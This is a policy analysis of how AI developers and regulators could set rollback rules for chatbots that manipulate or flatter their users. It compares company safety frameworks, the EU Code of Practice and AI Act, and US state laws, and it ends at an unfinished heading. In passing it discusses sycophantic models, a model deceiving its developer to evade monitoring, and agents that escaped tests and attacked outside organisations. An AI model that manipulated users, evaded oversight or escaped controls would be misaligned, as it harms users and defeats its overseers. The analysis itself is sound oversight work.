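Managers sometimes have good reason to override a rule, by skipping a required step or ending it early. Clinical trials offer a way to hold them accountable when they do. The protocol *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery*, for a trial in bowel cancer that has spread within the abdomen, contains fixed stopping criteria, such as fewer than half the patients in the experimental group completing the surgery. The steering committee still makes the final decision, but it notifies the ethics committee whenever it departs from the monitoring committee's advice.

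Many trials may lack such a provision. Eckstein, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Charting the content of data monitoring committee charters for clinical trials*, examined 13 charters, all of which made the committee purely advisory. Three required the sponsor or trial leaders to respond to the committee's recommendations by a set time. Only two explained how to handle a disagreement between the committee and the sponsor or trial leaders. One called for an outside arbitrator, and the other allowed the committee to disband but barred its members from making public announcements about their recommendations or the sponsor's decision. The sample was small and not random, partly because charters are hard to obtain.

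A chatbot developer should require anyone who overrides the rule to record in writing their name, the step the rule called for, why they didn't take it, and what evidence would prove them wrong. The override should expire after, say, 72 hours, so that the original step takes effect unless someone signs again. If managers override nine alarms in ten, the alarm threshold may be too low, or the managers may not intend to follow the rule. An auditor can use the written reasons to judge which is more likely.

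Lifting a restriction should take more authority than imposing one. In the athletes' trial, the lead investigator can act alone to suspend the sessions but not to restart them. A chatbot developer could let any duty analyst apply containment but require two signatures to end it, one from the owner of the safety case and one from someone not responsible for the product's growth. A chief technology officer can reasonably settle disputes about outages, but may have too large a stake in the product to settle disputes about manipulation.

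Those two people need better evidence than a normal flag rate. Under an error budget, the freeze ends when the service is back within its objective. But a prompt patch can lower the flag rate without changing the model's underlying tendency, so a normal rate may show only that the patch is working. Tipton and Bramley similarly say that when errors spike with every release, engineers shouldn't consider them resolved just because they disappear between releases. Once the model has passed tests without the patch, the developer should remove the patch for a small share of users first, then for everyone.

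Someone with no responsibility for growth may also have little reason to end a restriction that no longer helps, so users who depend on the restricted feature need a review date. If reviewers have looked properly by then and found no manipulation, the restriction should end unless the owner of the safety case gives written reasons to extend it.

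## What do developers' frameworks specify, and what do they leave open?

Google and OpenAI list harmful manipulation among the severe risks in their published safety frameworks, but neither company states how much manipulation by a released model would make it restrict or withdraw the model. Anthropic's main safety policy sets no threshold for manipulation.

Safety frameworks are documents in which AI developers describe how they will identify severe risks, test for them and keep them at an acceptable level. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists features that many frameworks share, including conditions for halting development, a schedule of tests before and after release, and oversight from inside and outside the company. Developers intend to halt development if a model gains a worrying capability before they have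 safeguards ready for it. A chatbot that starts to flatter its users may not have gained any capability, so it may not trigger a halt.

### Google's capability level

Google's framework, now in version 3.1 (April 2026), centers on critical capability levels, which are levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm if the company took no precautions. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe harm could reasonably follow. Google calls this level exploratory and gives no figure for how many people a model would have to influence, or how strongly.

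The level concerns what a model can do when someone misuses it, not how often it manipulates people unprompted. In an invented example, model A changes the minds of 30 per cent of the people it tries to manipulate, but it tries in only 1 in 100,000 ordinary conversations. Model B changes the minds of 10 per cent but tries in 1 in 500 conversations. If each model has 10 million conversations a day, A successfully manipulates 30 people a day and B manipulates 2,000. A capability threshold set at a 20 per cent success rate would flag A but not B.

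Google considers a model's propensities (what it tends to do) when deciding whether to accept the risk that the model will undermine human control. Google could extend that approach to manipulation of users.

Google sets alert thresholds slightly below the critical levels to give itself some warning before a model reaches one. When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level, with outside experts if needed, and draws up a response plan. If the risk still looks acceptable and the model is far from the critical level, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. This change is reasonable if Google put the threshold in the wrong place. But a company that can respond to an alert by changing the threshold should publish its reasons, and Google doesn't promise to.

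Google requires a safety case only when a model reaches a critical level, and it treats a model below every level as an acceptable risk. It says safety cases "may be updated" after monitoring, but a chatbot that flatters lonely people without reaching the manipulation level has no safety case about manipulation to update.

A new version of a model can also go without a full assessment. Google repeats its critical capability assessment only if the version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if that gain could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk. An update that changed only the model's tone would not meet the first condition, even if the new tone was very manipulative.

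When Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider other companies' models. If a rival's model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, releasing Google's own model probably adds little risk. This reasoning works for fraudsters, who can switch to the rival's model, but not for people deceived by Google's chatbot, because the existence of a worse chatbot does not reduce the harm to them.

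### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) on 15 April 2025, ten days before it finished rolling out the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. The framework focuses on three "tracked" areas of capability, which Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists as biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI also lists areas for further research, such as nuclear and radiological risks, but persuasion is in neither list.

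OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the new version as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, and left the subject to its other safety measures. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion but did not think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility.

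The old category would probably not have stopped the April update. Its "critical" threshold required content persuasive enough to get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests, and a model that praises a bad business idea falls far short of that. But keeping the category would have given OpenAI a reason to continue testing for persuasion and an obvious place to add a threshold for milder manipulation.

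Another critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praised the 2025 version's clearer structure but concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment". The framework's sections on safeguards mostly do not specify how confident OpenAI has to be that they work. A rule for manipulation would have the same weakness if it required a filter without specifying how many manipulative replies the filter had to catch.

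In May 2026, OpenAI addressed manipulation again in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company intends to meet its obligations under California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice. On publishing it, OpenAI (2026) said that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out the company's own priorities, still does not include manipulation among its tracked risks.

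OpenAI's governance framework defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior" and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. Its general definition of severe harm includes a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. A chatbot that manipulates its users is unlikely to cause an incident of that size. If a model contributed to one suicide a week, 52 people would die in a year, but each death would be a separate incident. The definition does not limit severe harm to single incidents of this size, so OpenAI could count such deaths together, but it hasn't committed to doing so.

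OpenAI describes tiers of capability, with examples, for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. For instance, a model reaches the top cyber tier if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The section on manipulation refers to "this risk tier" but never describes one. OpenAI also estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks, but not yet for manipulation.

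OpenAI argues that many of the risks of manipulation "are best addressed through system level mitigations", such as monitoring after release, rather than through tests before it. This is reasonable, since flattery that builds up over weeks is hard to reproduce in a laboratory. But if monitoring is the main safeguard, the public needs to know what OpenAI monitors and what result would make it act. OpenAI's framework sets no threshold for the amount of manipulation or the number of people affected.

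OpenAI describes a general procedure for incidents. It may learn of one from automated monitoring, employees, users' support tickets, regulators or the press. Staff use an internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan to decide whether the event counts as a safety incident and how severe it is. Response teams then look for the cause, contain the harm if necessary, and work on a longer-term solution. Complaints about manipulation could arrive through several of these channels, but how OpenAI handles them depends on definitions in the plan, which it has not published.

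OpenAI is more specific about when it will revise its Model Report, the document that records why it considers a model's risks acceptable. It will revise the report "as appropriate" if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that reasoning. Its examples are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, a change in use that materially raises the risk, and a serious incident. The second example could cover a homework helper that teenagers had started to confide in.

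Every six months, OpenAI also decides whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. It will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is less than a month from release, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU code. A chatbot that had become more manipulative but not more capable could meet the first condition, and would then need a new report only if the change in its behaviour met one of the other triggers for a new report.

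In the most promising commitment, OpenAI records before release its justification for accepting a model's risks, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. These conditions are effectively defeaters listed in advance. For a chatbot, one might be that confirmed manipulation in a random sample of traffic exceeds a given rate. OpenAI has not published any such condition for manipulation.

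OpenAI's governance framework assigns legal responsibility to companies rather than individuals. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in the United States, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible in the EU, where its board oversees systemic risk. For decisions about individual models, the framework refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework*, under which an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. This chain is clear for a planned launch, but a rollback outside working hours needs someone who can act before the group meets.

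OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) gives a newer account of the company's process. A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. OpenAI has introduced safety cases into this process and monitors its frontier models in most settings, inside and outside the company. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions. The safety reviews control whether a model advances, but to deal with manipulation after release, OpenAI would also need a rule for moving a model back a stage.

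Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the April 2025 version. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by December.

### Anthropic's voluntary policy and its compliance framework

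Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework that the company has revised repeatedly. Version 3.0 took effect in February 2026 and version 3.3 in May. The thresholds in Anthropic's log of these changes concern chemical and biological weapons and the automation of AI research. A rise in manipulation of Claude's users would not cross any of them.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped the company's earlier pledge to pause. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, relays an objection from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the policy abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when Anthropic cannot give enough assurance about risk. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate. Under that wording, an outsider could never show that Anthropic had failed to pause when it should have.

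The policy is stronger on review. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports covering all its deployed models. Since version 3.2 of the policy, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of its directors, can request an outside review of these reports and must approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 refined how the company handles updates on individual models between regular reports. A sign of manipulation would need such an update because it cannot wait for the next scheduled report.

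Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows that the company can write the kind of argument a manipulation case would require. Its case about misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, has eight numbered claims, including that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that the company's analysis of possible threats is sufficient. Anthropic could write similar claims about manipulation and attach a measurement and a threshold to each.

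Like OpenAI, Anthropic deals with manipulation in a document for regulators. It published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to comply with California's law and other requirements. The announcement did not list manipulation among the risks covered, but Anthropic's later summary does. According to that summary, the framework has a tiered system for assessing capabilities and covers responses to safety incidents. The company still describes the *Responsible Scaling Policy* as its statement of what best practice should be.

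### The frameworks and the nine parts of a rule

The table shows how far Google's framework, OpenAI's governance framework and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* provide the parts of a decision rule for manipulation in a released model.

| Part | Google, version 3.1 | OpenAI, May 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Partly: monitoring and incidents in general | Partly: monitoring, complaints and press reports in general | No |
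| Baseline | No | No | No |
| Threshold | No: only a capability level | No: tiers for other risks only | No: thresholds for other risks only |
| Time window | No | No | No |
| Confirmation step | Partly: experts assess capability after an alert | Partly: staff decide whether an event is an incident | No |
| Action | Partly: possible safeguards, but no rollback | Partly: "mitigate and contain" | No: only a general freedom to pause |
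| Responsible person | No: an unnamed "governance function" | Partly: response teams and an oversight board, but no named post | Partly: senior oversight of the policy, but not of manipulation |
| Deadline | No | No: only a six-monthly check of the Model Report | No |
| Condition for lifting the action | No | No | No |

None of the three has a complete entry in any row. OpenAI comes closest, because it names the channels through which complaints might arrive and has teams to handle them. But its framework does not make clear whether OpenAI would patch the model, withdraw it or leave it alone if manipulation on ChatGPT doubled.

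The missing baselines are surprising because two of the companies have already published figures that could help set them. Anthropic has published the share of Claude conversations with severe potential to distort users' view of reality, and OpenAI has published the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of heightened attachment. Neither company has publicly tied these figures to an action.

### Rules outside the frameworks

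A company could reasonably keep its rule for manipulation outside its framework. Google, for example, says its framework complements wider responsibility practices that deal with less severe risks. The obvious places to look for such a rule are usage policies, guidelines for models' behaviour and system cards.

Usage policies restrict what customers do. Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* (2026) reports that from 12 November Anthropic gathered several of its prohibitions into a section on deceptive campaigns. The section covers both commercial and political deception, including fake accounts and attempts to hide who is behind a message. Anthropic could use it to justify closing the account of a business that used Claude to pose as satisfied customers. Because the section applies to customers' conduct, it offers nothing to a user whom Claude itself has misled.

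Behaviour guidelines come closer, because they apply to the model. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes a 29 October update to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Its five values include honesty and human agency, and models should help users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals. A reply that exploits a user's loneliness to keep him talking would violate the agency value and meet this report's definition of manipulation.

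OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Model Spec, so a rule that withdrew a model after any departure from the Spec would withdraw all of them. To use the Spec as a trigger, OpenAI would have to decide how frequent or serious departures could become before it acted. For example, it could have reviewers check a random sample of conversations against the agency value each week, and require managers to act when failures rose by half.

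System cards contain the numbers that behaviour guidelines lack. OpenAI reports scores for sycophancy and emotional reliance in its cards for recent models, and in May 2025 it promised to treat such problems as possible grounds for blocking a launch. A card describes a model at the time of release, but its scores can serve as a baseline if staff later run the same test on the deployed version, with its current system prompt and filters.

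### A grading of twelve frameworks

Specific commitments are also scarce beyond these three companies and for risks other than manipulation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria come from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Each developer receives a score on each criterion, with supporting quotations and a suggested improvement.

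Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, which Stelling and colleagues take as evidence that developers could do much better with existing practices. The gap between this combined best practice and the median company was widest for governance, at 75 per cent against 20. Appointing an executive to be responsible for risk needs no breakthrough in AI research, yet the median score for having one was zero, and only Anthropic described a similar post in detail. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

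The study's most useful idea for a manipulation rule is to pair two kinds of indicator. A key risk indicator measures how dangerous the situation is, and a key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator reaches a certain level, the control indicator must reach a matching level. The developer derives both from a stated risk tolerance, the most harm it is willing to accept. If it cannot achieve the required level of control, it should pause development or deployment until it can.

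For example, suppose the developer of the chat assistant with a million conversations a day will tolerate at most 250 manipulative conversations reaching users each day. The risk indicator is the rate at which the model produces manipulative conversations before any filtering, and the control indicator is the share of those conversations that the safeguards stop.

| Conversations in which the model manipulates | Number per day | Share that safeguards must stop |
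|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 500 | 50% |
| 0.10% | 1,000 | 75% |
| 0.25% | 2,500 | 90% |
| 0.50% | 5,000 | 95% |

The assistant's normal rate is 0.10 per cent and its safeguards stop 80 per cent, so the assistant meets the requirement. After the bad update, the rate rises to 0.50 per cent. The safeguards would now have to stop 95 per cent, which they can't, so the developer has to restrict or withdraw the update. With safeguards that stop 80 per cent, the highest rate that keeps the total within 250 is 0.125 per cent. The developer could use that figure as its rollback threshold and justify it by citing the tolerance.

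A developer can use the pairing to decide where to put the threshold, but the rule still needs a time window and deadlines to limit how long a breach can last.

None of the twelve companies came close to this standard. All scored below 25 per cent for defining their risk tolerance, and many of their thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues also scored most companies near zero for commitments to look for risks outside their predefined categories. In early 2025, psychological harm from ordinary conversations was outside OpenAI's categories.

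The study argues that developers should keep checking safeguards throughout a model's life, because safeguards may work less well after release than in tests, and conditions can change while the model stays the same. For manipulation, the change might be a popular app that gives the model a flirtatious persona. A control indicator measured only once, before release, would not reflect that change.

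The scores have limits. Stelling and colleagues, working at the non-profit SaferAI, took their standard from a framework by Campos and colleagues. Campos also co-wrote the study, so the companies were partly graded against their graders' own proposal. The scores measure whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, and a company might do more in practice than it writes down. The scores also predate the 2026 versions of the Google and Anthropic frameworks and OpenAI's governance framework.

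### Is the vagueness justified?

Developers' main defence is that the research is at an early stage. Google calls research into manipulation as a severe risk "nascent" and says its risk assessments will often be partly subjective for now. OpenAI gives a similar reason for having no tiers. This is a good reason to leave out a numerical capability threshold, because nobody knows how persuasive a model would have to be to swing an election, and any figure chosen now would be close to a guess.

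The defence is less convincing for the rest of the rule. OpenAI also describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, but it published three of them with examples. And several parts of a rule don't depend on the science of manipulation. A company can already name the person who may order a rollback, or set a deadline for reading flagged conversations.

Developers can set even a rollback threshold with limited scientific evidence if reviewers compare replies from the old and new versions without knowing which is which. If reviewers mark three times as many of the new replies as manipulative, the developer has reason to roll back, even though a team with a stricter definition might have found more manipulative replies from both versions. Because the old version may also be at fault, as in April 2025, this comparison would suit an interim rule better than a permanent one.

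Developers can also argue that their internal procedures are more exact than their public ones. For example, OpenAI says its unpublished incident plan uses definitions "optimized for operational decision-making", so the plan may well specify severity levels and response times. OpenAI could keep exact thresholds private to prevent gaming and still disclose the person responsible, the deadline and the condition for lifting a restriction.

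Flexibility is another reason to leave rules open. In its 2024 review, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after its policy's three-month deadline. It said the delay had allowed better tests, concluded that its policies needed more flexibility, and extended the interval to six months. Rushed tests can be worse than late ones, but the public learned of the delay and the extension only because the policy set a specific deadline instead of requiring tests "as appropriate".

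Developers that make precise commitments in their frameworks may face a greater risk of fines. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises to roll back within 24 hours risks a fine if it takes 30, but would risk very little if it had promised only an appropriate response. Requiring every developer to state a deadline would remove this disadvantage for those that now choose to be precise.

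## What does the law require once a signal appears?

If a model appears to have contributed to a death, a developer that has signed the EU's code of practice must tell the regulator within ten days. Neither that code nor the main US laws on advanced models and companion chatbots set a level of manipulation at which a developer must withdraw a model.

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter*, published in July 2025, has the most detailed rules. It sets out what developers of the most advanced models should do about "systemic" risks, which come with the most powerful capabilities and can spread widely enough to affect the EU market or society as a whole. Signing is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, and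 xAI for the safety chapter only, but does not list Meta.

Companies that have not signed the Code still have duties under the AI Act. *Article 55*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires them to assess and mitigate systemic risks and to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code turns these duties into specific steps, and following those steps is a recognised way to show compliance, although it is not conclusive proof.

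### Does the Code cover a flattering chatbot?

Every signatory must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Samwald and colleagues define harmful manipulation as the risk that a model enables the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. It may involve persuasion, deception or messages tailored to the individual. Samwald and colleagues are especially concerned about influence that builds up over several exchanges or that people cannot reasonably detect.

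A campaign that uses a model to tailor lies to millions of voters clearly fits this definition, but an assistant that has learned to praise its users' bad ideas fits it less well. The assistant reaches a large population over many exchanges, but nobody chose flattery as a strategy or aimed it at anyone. However, under the Code, a model's own tendency to manipulate can be a source of systemic risk, and signatories should settle doubts about the list of risks in good faith by considering how likely and severe the harm is.

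The Code offers another way to cover such a chatbot. Signatories must look for systemic risks beyond the four, and the examples they must consider include risks to public mental health. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could plausibly meet the last two conditions. The first condition is harder to meet because much weaker chatbots also flatter people. A developer could therefore argue for leaving flattery out of its assessment, and the regulator would have to contest that argument.

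The kind of threshold the developer needs depends on the risk category it chooses. For harmful manipulation, it must define measurable risk tiers based on what the model can do, and may also take into account how the model tends to behave. If tiers are unsuitable for a risk outside the four, it may use other criteria, such as the rate of confirmed manipulation in a random sample of conversations. OpenAI's public governance framework describes no tier for manipulation, but the regulator receives an unredacted version.

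### From monitoring to withdrawal

Suppose a developer accepts that the Code covers manipulation of its own users, and complaints about its chatbot start to rise. Measure 3.5 already requires the developer to gather information about the model's tendencies and effects, including in its own products. The suggested methods include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels and checks of social media, but the developer only has to take them into account.

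The developer must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to a matching version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. If a prompt patch had hidden the chatbot's flattery, evaluators could use the second version to test the model without the patch. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's conditions, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

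The developer's duty to act on the complaints depends largely on what it wrote before release. Under Measure 7.2, its Model Report must list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting the model's risks would fail. Suppose one condition is that reviewers find more than 1 manipulative conversation in 1,000 in a random sample. If an audit then shows 2 in 1,000, the developer has clear grounds to update the report under Measure 7.6. If the condition is only that "significant new evidence of harm" emerges, managers can argue for weeks about whether the audit result is significant.

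Other grounds for an update include a material change in the model's behaviour or use, a serious incident or near miss, and a finding that the original tests were misleading. An update requires a fresh assessment of the model's systemic risks, not just an edit to a document.

The developer must complete the assessment within "a reasonable amount of time", which could mean months. Once it has approved the new report, it has five business days to give access to the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models. If the developer deliberately changes the model and the change itself undermines the justification, it must finish both the assessment and the report before releasing the change.

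Under Measure 4.2, a developer that determines the risk is no longer acceptable, or foresees that it soon won't be, must restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", add safeguards and reassess the risk. This is the closest the Code comes to a rollback rule, but it has no numerical trigger for manipulation, and the developer itself decides whether the risk is acceptable. The company in the earlier example, which argued for two months while its chatbot manipulated people, could therefore say that it was still deciding.

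This openness is understandable. The Code covers risks as different as bioweapons and election interference, and it could hardly set one threshold rate of manipulation for both a tutoring app and a companion app. But it could have required each signatory to set its own threshold and a deadline for acting once that threshold is crossed.

### Who is responsible

Measure 8.1 separates the people who own a risk from those who monitor them. In the arrangement that Samwald and colleagues treat as sufficient, senior executives such as the head of research or head of product own the risks their work creates and manage the response to serious incidents. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not run research or product development, supports and monitors them. A board committee oversees both groups, and internal auditors check that the system works.

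This makes someone with much to lose from a rollback responsible for responding to signs of manipulation. A head of product knows how the chatbot works and can act quickly, but may have a target for daily user numbers. The independent executive can watch the decision, but the Code does not give that person the power to order a rollback. A developer could add that power in its own rules, for instance by letting the chief risk officer impose containment and requiring both executives to agree before it ends.

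### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Under Measure 9.3, which covers serious incidents, the developer must send an initial report within the periods below unless circumstances are exceptional.

| What the model contributed to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
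| Serious harm to mental or physical health, or to property or the environment; breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The period starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, not when the harm occurs. Suspecting involvement "with reasonable likelihood" is enough, even if the model contributed only indirectly. A death could therefore still require a report if a newspaper covers it months later. Under the Code, developers should also review police and media reports, social media and incident databases, so a company can't properly postpone the deadline by refusing to look.

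The initial report covers what happened, who was harmed, which model was involved and what the developer plans to do. The developer must then update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submit a final report with a root-cause analysis within 60 days of resolution. Rollback alone may not resolve an incident, because the developer must also repair the harm where possible and assess and mitigate any systemic risk connected with it.

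### An update like that of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update more than two months before the Code appeared. The table therefore applies the Code to a hypothetical developer that has signed it, accepts that it covers manipulation of users, and makes a similar mistake.

| Day | Event | What the Code requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer releases an update that testers found slightly off | A new assessment and Model Report before release, if it had reasonable grounds to think the update undermined its safety justification |
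| 2 | Complaints about flattery and bad advice rise sharply | Monitoring, but no action at any stated level of complaints |
| 4 | Engineers finish restoring the old version | Restriction or withdrawal, if the developer finds the risk unacceptable; no deadline |
| 22 | Staff read a transcript and suspect that the update contributed to a user's psychosis | Initial report by day 37 |
| 45 | Staff connect the update with a death reported in the press | Initial report by day 55 |

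The duty on day 0 could have prevented the episode, but whether it applied depends on what counted as reasonable grounds. The developer would say that ratings were good and the testers' unease was vague. The AI Office could answer that signatories must use state-of-the-art evaluations of a model's tendencies, and that a company that ran no test for sycophancy had failed to look for it. Such tests had existed since 2022. The outcome might depend on whether sycophancy belonged in the assessment of systemic risk.

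The Code adds almost no requirements between days 2 and 4. A developer that took three weeks to complete the rollback would not have missed any stated deadline, though the AI Office could still call its response inadequate. The first report is due 33 days after the rollback. If the update had misled 100,000 people in small ways without seriously harming any of them, the developer would probably not have had to file an incident report.

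### The ban on manipulative techniques

The AI Act also bans some manipulation. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, a copy of the legal text, the ban covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. All of these conditions must be met, according to *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator.

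A shop that instructs its AI sales assistant to frighten elderly customers into buying a useless medical device would clearly risk breaking this rule. The rule is harder to apply to an assistant that became ingratiating through training. The distortion does not have to be intended, but the word "purposefully" describes the technique, and it is debatable whether a habit that nobody wanted can be purposeful. A developer that confirmed the habit and kept the model in use would have a weaker defence, because it would have chosen to continue.

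The Act separately bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains. This ban covers vulnerability due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, but does not list ordinary loneliness in an adult. Because it covers age and does not include the word "purposefully", it may suit a chatbot that exploits a teenager's insecurity better than the general ban does.

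A regulator could not establish a breach of either ban from a flag rate alone. It would also need evidence of how the model affected people's behaviour and of actual or likely harm. The bans are more useful to a developer for deciding which single cases trigger an immediate review.

Both bans took effect in February 2025. A year later, the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any action under the Act's prohibitions and described responsibility for enforcing them as highly scattered. Which regulator would handle a manipulation case depends partly on who built the system. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the AI Office oversees a system when the same company built both it and the underlying model, as with ChatGPT. National authorities supervise most other systems, such as a companion app that a small company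 builds on someone else's model.

### What the Commission can do, and has done

The Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million.

The European Commission could respond to a manipulation signal in three steps. It can first demand documents, such as the weekly flag rates and the minutes of the meeting where the developer decided against a rollback. According to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 92*, it can then have the model evaluated, including by independent experts, through an API or the source code. Finally, according to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, it can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, or to add safeguards if the evaluation raises a serious and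 substantiated concern about systemic risk.

Article 93 can also give a decision rule legal force. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding. For example, a company under investigation could offer to roll back, within 48 hours of confirmation, any update that doubled the rate of confirmed manipulation. The Commission could then enforce those numbers, even though they appear in neither the Act nor the Code.

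The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. According to Mondaq, one group covered safety, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The answers may therefore show how developers watch for manipulation. The Commission did not name the companies that received the requests.

The European Commission's best-known inquiry concerns hacking. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had attacked outside organisations, and that it was unclear whether the AI Act covers models that escape from tests. By early December, the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January, according to people quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson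 said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information. The Commission has not announced any case about a chatbot manipulating its users.

### California and New York

The American laws on advanced models target catastrophes. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

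Manipulation of users will rarely qualify as a critical incident. One kind of critical incident is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving, for example, weapons, cyberattacks or a model that evades control. Deception also counts, but only if the model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI might therefore have to report a model that hid its reasoning from the company's engineers, but not one that persuaded a user to stop taking his medicine, unless another part of the definition applied. Loss of control that causes death or injury is also a critical incident, but ordinary flattery would be hard to describe that way.

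New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles California's law and also focuses on large-scale harm. It shortens the reporting period to 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred. This deadline would not apply to manipulation that falls outside the definition of an incident.

Laws on companion chatbots come closer to the relationship between a model and its user. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, with exceptions for customer service and some other uses. A general assistant with a memory may fall within that description. The operator must:

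- tell users that they are talking to an AI, if a reasonable person could think otherwise
- keep and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services
- remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human

From July 2027 operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. That count could show a sudden change, but it measures users' distress rather than what the model did to them. A chatbot that isolated people from their families without mentioning suicide would not affect the count. An early draft of SB 243 would have required operators to take steps against unpredictable rewards and other ways of encouraging people to keep chatting. Legislators dropped that provision, the one closest to addressing manipulation. The final law lets people harmed by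 a violation sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

New York has had its own law on AI companions since November 2025. It also requires a protocol for signs of suicidal thoughts, and companions must remind both adults and children during long conversations that they aren't human. The reminders don't address flattery from a chatbot that the user already knows is a machine.

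### The Federal Trade Commission

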